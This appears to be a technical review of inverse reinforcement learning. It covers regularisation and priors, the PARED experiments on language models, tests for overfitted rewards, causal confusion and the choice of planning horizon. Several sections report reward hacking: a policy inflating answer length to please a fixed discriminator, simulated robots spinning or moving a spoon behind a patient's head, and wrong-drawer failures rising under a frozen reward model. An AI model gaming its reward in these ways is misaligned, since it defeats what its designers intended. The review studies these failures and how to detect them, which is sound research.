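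They warn that the likelihood lets the model set θ to zero and put everything into the individual terms. Suppose one cyclist behaves as if traffic has a weight of −3 and another as if it has a weight of −5. A shared weight of −4 with individual biases of +1 and −1 fits their rides perfectly, but so does a shared weight of zero with biases of −3 and −5, which contains no shared preference.

Their remedy is a squared penalty on the biases. In this example it gives −4, the average, because that minimizes the sum of the squared biases. This works only if people's errors roughly cancel. If the true value for traffic is −3 for both cyclists and the second one overestimates how bad traffic is, the penalty still gives −4.

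In grid worlds with five simulated demonstrators, Beliaev and Pedarsani found that IRLEED's policies did 30 per cent better on average than those from maximum entropy IRL. In one of these worlds, the demonstrators visited one corner too often by mistake. Standard IRL assigned too high a reward to that corner, while IRLEED removed most of the bias. IRLEED is not guaranteed to find the true reward, and outside the grid worlds the researchers measured only the policies' performance.

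### Priors learned from related tasks

A prior centred on zero knows nothing about the domain. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a better centre from earlier tasks:

1. Take a batch of earlier tasks and split the demonstrations for each into two groups.
2. Starting from common network parameters θ, adjust the reward for each task by a step of maximum entropy IRL on the first group.
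3. Measure how well the adjusted reward predicts the second group.
4. Change θ so that step 3 goes better, and repeat.

For a new task, the algorithm starts from θ and takes a few steps on the new demonstrations. Stopping early keeps the reward close to θ, much as a normal prior centred on θ would. The two are exactly equivalent only when the log-likelihood is quadratic in the parameters, so the analogy is loose for a deep network.

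The first test used small maps in which an agent had to reach one object, avoid two others and prefer some kinds of terrain. The researchers learned each reward on one map and tested it on another with the same objects rearranged, so memorising a route would not help. The learned prior worked well with fewer than ten demonstrations, while the other methods overfitted until they had at least ten. Training from scratch caught up at around twenty demonstrations.

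They also ran experiments in simulated houses, with 1,004 training tasks and five demonstrations for each new task. On new tasks that required picking up an object and carrying it elsewhere, the learned prior succeeded 52 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for training from scratch. On pure navigation tasks, the gap was 3 percentage points.

The method assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. It worked with unfamiliar objects and houses, but the kinds of task were the same. How the prior is learned also matters. Ordinary pre-training, which fits one reward to all the earlier tasks and then adjusts it, did worse than starting from scratch. And although the method needs fewer demonstrations of the new task, it first needs demonstrations of many others, in this case a thousand.

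### Staying near the demonstrated states

Pessimism means assuming that actions are bad if the data contain no evidence about them. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the values computed in the inner loop. In the paper's example, an expert always turns left in a branching tree. With 20 forks, the tree has about a million end points, and an early guess at the reward may wrongly assign a high reward to any of them. An ordinary learner might have to search the whole tree, while a pessimistic one gives every unseen right turn a low value and goes left.

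The researchers tested four pessimistic algorithms on four simulated walking and running tasks. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the pessimistic algorithm reached 90 per cent of the expert's performance in fewer rounds than a standard method that also reused the expert's data. In a hard-to-explore maze, one pessimistic algorithm reached 97 per cent of expert performance, compared with 74 per cent for behaviour cloning and 21 per cent for the standard method.

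These results show that learning is faster, but not that the reward is more accurate. The walking and running tests also used about 64 expert trajectories each, so they are weak evidence about learning from five. Pessimism assumes that the learner can do what the expert does. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be the wrong approach when the learner must reach the same goal by a different path, for instance because the expert was responding to something the learner cannot see.

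Keeping to familiar states is often sensible for imitation. But a low value for an unfamiliar state is misleading if read as a preference, because it reflects missing data. A pessimistic learner would avoid the new canal path, even though the cyclist has never had a chance to reject it.

### PARED: a reward with eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) tests a deliberately small reward function on language models, with both few and many demonstrations. Its method, PARED, treats a whole answer as one action and describes it with eight numbers. Two are another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, five are the proportions of automatically identified topics, and one is the answer's length.

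A logistic discriminator learns to distinguish demonstrated answers from the policy's own. Its inputs are the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, so it has 44 weights plus a constant, and a squared penalty keeps the weights small. The reward is the log of the probability it assigns to an answer being a demonstration. Reinforcement learning then raises this reward, while a second penalty keeps the policy close to where it started. The discriminator is refitted throughout training, with the original data and recent answers weighted equally.

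GPT-5.1 wrote half the demonstrations for adults and half for children, and each audience had its own discriminator. Even the smaller set of 500 therefore gave each discriminator 250 demonstrations, too many for 45 parameters to separate by chance.

The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions. The researchers started PARED either from this model or from a version first trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is behaviour cloning for language models. Another language model compared the trained models' answers with the original model's on 400 new prompts per audience, judging each pair in both orders. Win rates exclude ties, which are pairs where the verdict changed with the order.

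| Method | Start | 500 demonstrations: win rate (95% interval) | 4,000 demonstrations: win rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Original model | 57.9% (54.0–61.7) | 79.0% (75.7–81.9) |
| PARED | Original model | 64.6% (60.6–68.3) | 72.1% (68.4–75.5) |
| PARED | After SFT | 65.5% (61.6–69.1) | 85.8% (83.0–88.2) |

With 500 demonstrations, PARED's small reward did better than cloning (SFT), although the intervals overlap slightly. With 4,000, cloning did better when both started from the original model. From that start, the eightfold increase in data added 21 points to SFT but fewer than 8 to PARED. One would expect this if a small reward class has so few weights that a few demonstrations are enough to fit them and more data adds little, while cloning can keep picking up details that the eight features leave out. Combining the two methods worked best when data was plentiful.

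The advantage with scarce data is less certain than the table suggests. With 500 demonstrations, PARED from the original model beat SFT by 68 to 47 per cent for adults but lost by 61 to 69 per cent for children. The gain from using PARED after SFT also depends on the features. In separate runs without the length feature, PARED after SFT won 58.0 per cent with 500 demonstrations, the same as SFT alone. PARED from the original model won 70.7 per cent in those runs, but the researchers had picked the training checkpoints using the same judgments they reported, which probably inflates the result.

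Some of PARED's success also comes from its features. The researchers trained the original model to maximise the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without learning from the demonstrated answers. Its win rate was 72.4 per cent, level with PARED's 72.1 per cent from 4,000 demonstrations. The two scores already include much of how another model rates answers, and the learned weights added nothing measurable when training started from the original model. The weights did help after SFT, where PARED reached 85.8 per cent and maximising the average score reached 73.8 per cent.

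The results with plentiful data also varied. On a different set of prompts, with 4,000 demonstrations by another model, PARED started from the original model had a win rate of 71.7 per cent, against 56.1 for SFT. With Gemma 3 4B as the policy on the first set of prompts, PARED started from the original model barely improved on it, at 51.7 per cent. All the intervals reflect the limited number of test prompts, not variation between training runs. The demonstrations were also written by a model, and Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), who trained more than 500,000 agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones when comparing such algorithms.

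With more data, a much larger reward class can work. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, learned a full neural reward from 10,000 model-written summaries. Their one-billion-parameter model's win rate against the larger model that wrote the summaries rose from 24 per cent after SFT to 33 per cent. They also prove a bound on the gap between a reward's fit to n demonstrations and its fit to unlimited data. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so going from 500 to 4,000 demonstrations cuts it by a factor of 2.8. But it holds for a single reward fixed in advance, and searching a large class for the best-fitting reward weakens the guarantee, just as picking the best of 1,000 random features does.

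### The length shortcut

A reward with few features can still fail badly once a policy optimises it. Wiliński and colleagues repeated the 4,000-demonstration run after SFT but fitted the discriminator only once, at the start. That discriminator gave longer answers higher scores. With length measured in units of 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), the weights on length and its square were +2.57 and +2.75 for adults, and +3.75 and +0.88 for children.

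The policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. For adults, the length terms alone, without their products with other features, multiply the odds that the discriminator classifies an answer as a demonstration by about ten over that range. By the end, the discriminator scored a demonstration above one of the policy's answers only about 8 per cent of the time. The policy had surpassed the expert by the reward's standard, but its win rate had fallen from 79.0 to 58.1 per cent.

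With regular refitting, the average length stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate reached 85.8 per cent. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with win rates of 83.7 per cent with a fixed discriminator and 84.6 per cent with refitting. When training started from the original model, the fixed reward did not cause the same runaway growth in length.

The fault was easy to find because the features were named, so anyone could read the weights on length. But neither the named features nor the 4,000 demonstrations prevented it. The discriminator needed examples of the long answers that the policy had begun to write, which could come only from the policy itself.

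## Testing whether a learned reward has overfitted

The damage from PARED's length shortcut appeared only after a policy had optimised the reward. Two tests can catch some faults before then, with less computation than training a policy. An analyst can check how well the reward predicts held-out demonstrations and measure its distance from other rewards.

### Predicting held-out demonstrations

The analyst fits the reward to some of the demonstrations, then measures how much probability the resulting policy gives to the actions in the rest, usually as the average log-probability per action. The test requires no new data and no knowledge of the true reward.

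The analyst should hold out whole trajectories, not single steps. If a random fifth of all steps is held out, about 96 per cent of them have at least one neighbouring step in the training data, and neighbouring steps usually have nearly the same state and action. A model that has memorised each run will therefore score well. The discriminator that memorised block positions failed on new demonstrations, but it would probably have passed a test on single steps, because every held-out step would have come from a run whose block positions were also in the training data.

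If the reward is meant to apply to new people, the analyst should test it on people whose demonstrations were not used to fit it. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, held out vessels in this way from a set of 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They fitted rewards to 1,939 voyages by 134 vessels and tested them on 833 voyages by 41 other vessels.

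With few demonstrations, the score is unreliable. Five held-out mornings of the cyclist's commute have a 53 per cent chance of including no road ride, and when they include none, a traffic weight of −6 scores better than the true weight of −3. Leave-one-out testing, which holds out each morning in turn and fits the other nine, does not solve the problem. If the cyclist rode through the park on all ten mornings, every fit drives the weight towards minus infinity and predicts the held-out morning almost perfectly.

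Passing this test shows that the induced policy predicts the demonstrator's next action in situations like the recorded ones, but not that it can complete a journey. In the Arctic data, a neural reward learned by adversarial IRL predicted held-out actions better than a linear reward learned by maximum causal entropy IRL, by 51 per cent when each vessel counted equally. But when Vaidheeswaran and colleagues generated whole routes, those from the linear reward were 0.77 times the correct length, while those from the neural reward were at least 12 times too long. Simulating whole trajectories is therefore a worthwhile addition to the test. The best predictor was a sequence model that used no reward and predicted the next move from the voyage so far.

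### Why good prediction is weak evidence about the reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that two rewards can produce nearly identical policies yet rank policies in nearly opposite orders. Such a pair of rewards exists however small the allowed difference between the two policies, and for every continuous behavioural model, meaning one in which a small enough change to the reward changes the action probabilities only slightly. The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are both continuous.

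The theorem's conditions are mild. The world has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can reach every state. The set of rewards considered includes all those of some fixed size, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared reward values. The measure of difference between policies must count two policies as close when their action probabilities are nearly equal. The theorem holds even when γ and the transition probabilities are correct. Skalse and Abate also prove that even slight mistakes about either can cause large errors.

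The cyclist example shows how this can happen. A reward of zero everywhere can be shaped so that entering the park gives 4.5 and arriving at the office from the park gives −5. With γ = 0.9, both routes are still worth 0. Two versions of this shaped reward, one with 0.01 added for entering the park and one with 0.01 subtracted, are almost the same and neither is small, but the park is the better route under the first and the road is better under the second. With β = 1, a cyclist with the first reward takes the park on 50.25 per cent of mornings, and a cyclist with the second takes it on 49.75 per cent. An analyst would need about 108,000 mornings, or almost 300 years, to tell with 95 per cent confidence which reward the cyclist had.

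The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that such pairs exist but does not show that they are common. Both cyclists in the example are almost indifferent between the routes, so an analyst with good reason to think the demonstrator is not indifferent can exclude rewards like theirs. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward stays in the set.

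Strong preferences cause a milder version of the problem. A cyclist with a traffic weight of −8 takes the road on 0.09 per cent of mornings, and a cyclist with a weight of −12 takes it on 0.002 per cent. Any realistic held-out test would give the two weights the same score. But if the park closes and the only alternative to the road is a hill with an effort penalty of 10, the cyclist with a weight of −8 would prefer the road and the other would prefer the hill.

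The difficulty remains even if we assume the demonstrator is perfectly optimal. The theorem does not cover that model, because a tiny change in reward can switch the best action, but the model still does not determine how suboptimal policies rank.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

A bad reward can still predict well, so the analyst may want to compare rewards directly. The Euclidean distance between two rewards is a misleading measure. Suppose the cyclist can now choose between the road, the park and a steep street with an effort penalty of 5. The true reward is 7 for the road, 5 for the steep street, 0 for entering the park and 10 for arriving from it. Multiplying every number by ten gives a reward that is 119 units away but ranks policies the same way. If the true reward is instead divided by 1,000, the result and its negative are only 0.03 apart, but they rank all policies in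 opposite orders.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, solve this by standardising both rewards before comparing them. STARC is a family of distances, and one of the simplest works like this:

1. Pick a fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, and compute V, its expected return from each state under the reward.
2. Replace the reward for each action with its expected reward − V(state) + γ × (expected V of the next state). This removes potential shaping. It also removes differences in how a reward divides an action's expected reward among the possible outcomes.
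3. Divide all the resulting numbers by the square root of the sum of their squares, which removes scale. If they are all zero, leave them as they are.
4. Do the same with the other reward, and take the Euclidean distance between the two results. Halving it, as Skalse and Abate do, gives a number between 0 and 1.

For the cyclist, the road, steep street and park are worth 7, 5 and 9, so a random choice is worth 7 on average. Step 2 turns these values into 0, −2 and 2, and step 3 turns them into 0, −0.71 and 0.71. Arriving from the park becomes 0 because the cyclist has no choice there. The reward with the fitted traffic weight of −2.39 is 0.09 away from the true reward. The reward with a weight of −6 is 0.35 away and wrongly ranks the steep street above the road.

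A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are roughly at right angles once standardised, which makes the distance between them about 0.71. A reward that ranks all policies equally is 0.5 away from any reward that does not.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance between the learned and true rewards is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. If someone switches to a policy that the learned reward ranks at least as high as the old one, the loss under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, is at most a constant times the distance. If the distance is large, some such switch must cause a large loss. Across 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small environments, STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared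 with 0.78 for EPIC, an older distance that does not use the transition probabilities.

Distance estimates are less reliable in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, because sampling noise always adds to the distance. The estimates still ranked five rewards correctly, so they are safer for ranking rewards than for checking one against a fixed threshold. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that EPIC also needs samples of most transitions, including impossible ones. A 10 by 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. STARC avoids some of these problems but needs the value function V, which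 can take almost as much computation as a new policy.

All these distances compare the learned reward with a second reward. In benchmarks, the second reward is the true one, which the designers wrote. With real demonstrators, nobody knows the true reward, but an analyst can still measure how much the learned reward depends on the particular demonstrations. To do this, the analyst resamples the recorded trajectories with replacement, refits the reward, and repeats the process many times.

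For the ten mornings with two road rides, almost all the refitted rewards are within 0.2 of the original fit when the steep street is open. But 11 per cent of the resamples contain no road rides, and their refits are 0.77 from the original and rank the steep street above the road. An average over all the refits would hide this. The distances also depend on which routes are open. If only the road and the park are open, 97 per cent of the refits are at distance 0, because they all favour the park. The analyst should therefore compute distances in the environment where the reward will be used.

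Agreement between refits shows that the reward depends little on which demonstrations were recorded, but the reward can still be wrong. A wrong discount factor or a very strong prior can bias every refit in the same way.

Even when a reference reward exists, a small distance from it may not predict how well a reward trains a policy. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances when the true reward is available, because they don't require training a policy. However, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports almost no correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score in experiments with repeatedly redesigned rewards for simulated robots (−0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on the other). The researchers measured the distance only on transitions that a competent policy makes, but a policy in training starts out incompetent and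 needs guidance on other transitions.

### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

The test that takes the most compute is to freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it from a random start, and check how that policy behaves. Most reward-learning algorithms already train a policy alongside the reward, but good behaviour from that policy doesn't show that the final reward can train a new one. The reward changes while the original policy learns, and the final version may only usefully guide a policy that is already good.

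McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Their algorithm always learned rewards from 2,000 simulated comparisons between short pieces of behaviour, but they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. More training made the original policies better but the new ones worse. The researchers suspect that the better policies supplied mostly examples of good running, so the reward was learned from few examples of the poor running that every new policy starts with.

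In a grid world with two rooms, McKinney and colleagues found that new policies trained on a single learned reward sometimes did much better than the original policy and sometimes earned almost nothing. When they averaged five rewards fitted to different resamples of the data, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Each learned reward gave high values to some unvisited states by accident, and averaging made these values less extreme.

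IRL from demonstrations has the same problem. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) gave an adversarial method 100 expert trajectories for each of several simulated robots. New policies trained on the final rewards did far worse than the expert, even in the original environment, and the four-legged robot ended with a negative score. Classical IRL effectively trains a new policy in full each time the reward changes, whereas adversarial methods only improve the existing policy a little. Sapora and colleagues greatly improved the results by averaging five rewards, occasionally restarting the policy during IRL, and training the discriminator on the behaviour of all past policies instead of only the latest.

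### Causal confusion

A learned reward can also depend on something that merely accompanies what the person wants. Researchers call this causal confusion. Tien, He and colleagues studied it in three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They learned each reward from 52,326 comparisons (the number of possible pairs among 324 trajectories) and tested it on comparisons between 60 new trajectories. They then trained policies on the learned and true rewards.

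| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, almost every training trajectory approached the patient's mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore depended on how far the spoon was in front of the mouth instead of the distance between them. Both quantities fall as the spoon approaches, but the first becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head earned a higher reward than feeding. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

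Tien and colleagues also ruled out poor policy training as the explanation. In all three tasks, the bad policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the good policy trained on the true reward. An analyst without the true reward can make the same check by comparing the new policy's score with the demonstrator's. If a policy that behaves badly scores higher than the demonstrator, the learned reward is wrong, but if it scores lower, the training may have failed.

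Tests that need less computation, such as validation accuracy or EPIC distance on the training data, would not have revealed the problem. In experiments with noisy comparisons, some rewards with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5 per cent. On the training data, the noisy rewards were also closer to the true reward by EPIC distance than the noise-free ones, but they were further from it on the states that the new policies visited. Adding a penalty for leaving the training data made performance even worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too.

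### Later findings on retraining

The studies by McKinney et al. and Tien et al. predate 2025, and both learned rewards from comparisons instead of demonstrations. Later work has found the same faults in newer systems, along with some partial remedies. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes language-model rewards that depend on an answer's length or style, a fault much like PARED's length shortcut. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that asking people why they prefer a trajectory significantly reduces causal confusion.

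*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeats McKinney and colleagues' test on rewards corrected with human feedback. New policies trained on these rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but the glucose policy got worse with much longer training. A passing result therefore holds only for roughly the amount of training used in the test, so an analyst who expects the reward to be optimised further should test it with more training.

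A policy's success rate can also rise while one kind of failure becomes more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy to open the middle one of several drawers, using a frozen reward model that scores camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 per cent, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1 per cent. When they trained the same policy on actual task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. The reward model scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance.

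The explanation also provides a check that needs no training. Fine-tuning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by exp(reward/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Suppose successes and wrong-drawer failures both score 0.8, all other failures score 0.2, and λ is 0.5. Success then rises from 17 to 33 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 27 per cent, while other failures become less frequent.

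An analyst can therefore run the starting policy, group the results by type of outcome, and compare the average reward for each type. A bad outcome will become more common during training if its average reward is higher than that of the outcomes it could replace. Luo and colleagues report that this prediction held in all nine studies where they tested it. In a stacking task, the comparison correctly identified the one arrangement of blocks, out of three, in which training would make the robot stack the wrong block more often. The rate in that arrangement rose from 20 to 69 per cent.

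Passing the retraining test shows that a particular algorithm, trained for a particular time in a particular environment, can learn good behaviour from the reward. That is enough if the aim is a policy for that environment, but it does not identify the demonstrator's preferences. For example, the cyclist's weight of −6 would pass as long as the park stays open and the weight is used with the same wrong γ that produced it. Retraining in a changed environment and asking the demonstrator to judge the result is a harder test, and more informative about those preferences.

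### Choosing the next check

No single test separates ambiguity, overfitting and misspecification, but they tend to produce different combinations of results.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The reward predicts training trajectories much better than held-out ones | Overfitting | Refit with fewer features or a stronger penalty, or add trajectories |
| A weight keeps growing for as long as the fit runs | Overfitting to a sample with no counterexample | Change the prior and see how far the weight moves |
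| Refits on resampled trajectories predict equally well but are far apart | Overfitting or ambiguity | Add demonstrations of the same kind; if the distance does not shrink, record a different environment |
| Refits agree, but their held-out errors all go in the same direction | Misspecification | Change the behavioural model or add a missing feature |
| Refits agree and predict well, but the demonstrator rejects their recommendations in a changed environment | Misspecification or ambiguity | Refit with other discount factors and see whether the weights change while the predictions stay the same |
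| A new policy behaves badly but outscores the demonstrations | Ambiguity about states the demonstrations never reach, or overfitting | Find the feature it exploits, then refit with its trajectories as examples of what to avoid |
| A new policy behaves badly and scores below the demonstrations | Probably failed policy training, not the reward | Train for longer and from other random starts |

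## Choosing the planning horizon

The inner loop needs a discount factor each time it solves for a policy. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that when data are scarce, a discount factor smaller than the demonstrator's own often yields a policy that copies the demonstrator better. They call the value used during learning the effective discount factor, written γ here, with γ₀ for the demonstrator's. A common rule of thumb converts a discount factor into a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which gives 100 steps for 0.99 and 10 for 0.9.

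A shorter horizon also reduces the computation in the inner loop. Value iteration multiplies its error by γ on each sweep through the states, so cutting the error by 99% takes about 458 sweeps at γ = 0.99 but only 44 at γ = 0.9.

### Why planning less far ahead can help

The idea comes from ordinary planning, where an agent estimates the transition probabilities from data. Suppose the cyclist is unsure whether the park's far gate is open, and gets nothing for the trip if it is locked. With γ = 0.9, the road is worth 7 and the park is worth 9 times the probability that the gate is open. The park is therefore the better choice only if that probability is above about 78 per cent, and an estimate from a few mornings could easily fall on the wrong side of that threshold. With γ = 0.6, the park is worth at most 6, so the planner takes the road however bad the estimate is. If the gate is in fact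 always open, a patient cyclist loses 2 units by taking the road.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, measured this trade-off in 1,000 random worlds with 10 states and 2 actions each. They evaluated the agents with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. On average, the best γ for planning was well below 0.99, even with 50 recorded trajectories, and it rose as the data grew.

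They explain the result by counting the policies that can be optimal when the reward is fixed and the transition probabilities vary. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so only one policy can be optimal (assuming no ties). As γ approaches 1, the count rises to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies in worlds of this size. A planner with a small γ therefore has fewer policies to choose from and fewer ways to fit noise in the data.

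Xu and colleagues apply this argument to IRL, where the transition probabilities are known and the reward is not.

### The bound, term by term

Their theorem assumes a deterministic, optimal demonstrator, rewards between 0 and Rmax, and N state-action pairs. The proof treats the states in those pairs as independent, uniformly random draws. The loss is the return that the induced policy gives up compared with the demonstrator's, from whichever starting state makes the gap largest. Both returns use the true reward and γ₀. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for γ no larger than γ₀,

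loss ≤ 2Rmax/(1 − γ)² × √(ln(SM/2δ) / 2N) + Rmax(γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

where S is the number of states and M is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ.

The first term, the estimation error, shrinks as N grows and increases with M. It also increases steeply with γ, because an error in the reward for each step adds up over a longer horizon. The second term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon. It equals the maximum possible return with discount factor γ₀ minus the maximum possible return with γ, so it falls to zero when γ reaches γ₀.

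This example uses γ₀ = 0.99, N = 1,000, S = 100 and δ = 0.05. With nine actions per state, as in the experiments, M lies between 1 and 9¹⁰⁰. The table gives each term in units of Rmax.

| γ | Estimation error if M = 1 | Estimation error if M = 9¹⁰⁰ | Planning too short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 99 | 99.1 to 99.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 98 | 98.5 to 100.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.9 | 16.8 | 95 | 97.9 to 111.8 |
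| 0.9 | 11.8 | 67.3 | 90 | 101.8 to 157.3 |
| 0.99 | 1,175 | 6,732 | 0 | 1,175 to 6,732 |

No policy can lose more than 100, the value of receiving Rmax at every step forever. Even with M = 1, the bound is at least 97.9 for every γ, so it rules out almost nothing. Yet 1,000 random pairs have a 99.6 per cent chance of covering all 100 states, in which case the analyst knows the demonstrator's entire policy and could copy it with no loss. At best, the bound shows whether each error grows or shrinks as γ changes, but it is too loose to estimate the error's size usefully.

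### Does the proof hold?

The overfitting explanation depends on M growing with γ, where M is the number of policies that are optimal for at least one reward in a class. The class contains the rewards that give each state a single best immediate action. Xu and colleagues claim that M is 1 at γ = 0 and can grow to nearly the total number of policies as γ approaches 1. But M is 1 at γ = 0 only if each state's best immediate action is the same for every reward in the class.

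If the reward can differ between actions in the same state, the class includes, for any deterministic policy, a reward of 1 for following it and 0 for departing from it. The policy is optimal for that reward at every γ, including γ = 0, so M is the number of all deterministic policies, whatever the horizon. Jiang and colleagues warned that in their own setting, too, every policy could be optimal at every γ if the reward were also allowed to vary.

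According to the appendix, M is 1 at γ = 0 because each reward in the class has only one optimal policy. That follows only if all the rewards share the same best immediate action in each state. An earlier version of the paper, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), does call the best action in each state "fixed". But this is a strong assumption, because the analyst would have to know which action has the highest immediate reward in every state before seeing any demonstrations. It also conflicts with a footnote in the paper, which describes the class as excluding only ties.

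Even with fixed actions, M jumps from 1 at γ = 0 to a larger value that is the same at every other γ. The appendix shows that a policy which is optimal at one γ is also optimal at any larger γ for some other reward in the class. That reward is the original minus an amount that depends only on the state, so the best immediate action stays the same. Adding such an amount instead keeps the policy optimal at any smaller γ above zero.

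In the cyclist's example, the road gives a reward of 7 immediately and the park gives nothing until the next step, so only the road can be optimal at γ = 0. But at γ = 0.1, the park is the better route if arriving through it is worth 100 instead of 10. A small γ would restrict the policies if rewards had an upper limit and the highest immediate reward had to exceed the others by some minimum margin, but the definition of the class includes no such margin.

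The estimation term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N in the theorem, but the appendix derives a threshold that grows in proportion to √N. Xu and colleagues say this looks counterintuitive and argue that large errors still become less likely, but their argument does not reconcile the two formulas.

The second problem is that the term may not describe the reward an IRL algorithm learns. The proof bounds the distance from the true reward to the nearest reward compatible with the demonstrations. If γ = γ₀, the true reward is itself compatible, so this distance is zero however few demonstrations there are. But the algorithm may pick a different compatible reward that is far from the true one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the error of the learned reward may differ from the quantity they bound.

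The following part of the proof does hold. If the learned reward is wrong by at most ε for any state and action, then

loss ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ) + Rmax(γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

So an error of a given size can do more damage over a longer horizon. With ε = 0.1 and Rmax = 1, the first term is 2 at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.99. But the second term is 90 at γ = 0.9 and zero at γ = 0.99, so the total is lower at the full horizon (20 versus 92). For a fixed ε, a shorter horizon gives a lower total only if ε is more than half of Rmax. An intermediate γ can be best only if the reward error grows with γ. The proof does not establish that it does, so the case for a shorter horizon in IRL rests on experiments.

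### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues used four kinds of grid world. In all of them the agent has nine actions and moves at random 10 per cent of the time.

- Gridworld-simple has 100 states, and four randomly placed goals are worth 1 each.
- Gridworld-hard has 225 states and six such goals.
- Objectworld-linear has 100 states and ten coloured objects, which are worth 3 or 1 depending on their outer colour.
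- Objectworld-nonlinear has the same layout, but the reward is 1 near objects of both colours, −1 near only the second colour, and 0 elsewhere.

They generated 10 environments of each kind and tested two algorithms, linear-programming IRL and maximum entropy IRL. Linear-programming IRL looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator's actions better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. They scored each algorithm by its error count, the number of states where the induced policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator's.

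With little data, the number of errors generally fell as the horizon grew, reached a minimum, and then rose sharply. The horizon with the fewest errors was shorter than the demonstrator's in all four tasks, for both algorithms and every amount of data. With plentiful data, linear-programming IRL made few errors at short horizons and more as the horizon grew. Maximum entropy IRL still needed a somewhat longer horizon, because its reward was a weighted sum of state features and could not reproduce each action separately.

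The best γ was high when data were scarcest, dropped sharply as more arrived, and then rose slowly, whereas the bound would predict only a rise. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very few demonstrations, a long horizon helps because it carries information from the observed states to their unobserved neighbours. A short horizon is therefore not necessarily best when only a handful of demonstrations are available.

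The experiments are limited in two ways. The error count treats all departures alike, so an equally good route to the same goal can count as an error, and a disastrous move counts no more than a harmless one. The researchers also removed the usual penalty on large rewards from linear-programming IRL to isolate the effect of the horizon, so it remains unclear whether shortening the horizon further helps an analyst who already uses a penalty.

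In the maximum entropy tests, Xu and colleagues recorded new demonstrations for each horizon while keeping the total number of steps roughly constant. With 200 steps, a horizon of 20 gives 10 trajectories and a horizon of 5 gives 40, each from a new random starting state. The shorter horizons therefore had more varied data, which may explain part of their advantage. An analyst with a fixed set of recordings would have to cut them into shorter pieces, which Xu and colleagues say slightly undercounts visits to the final states.

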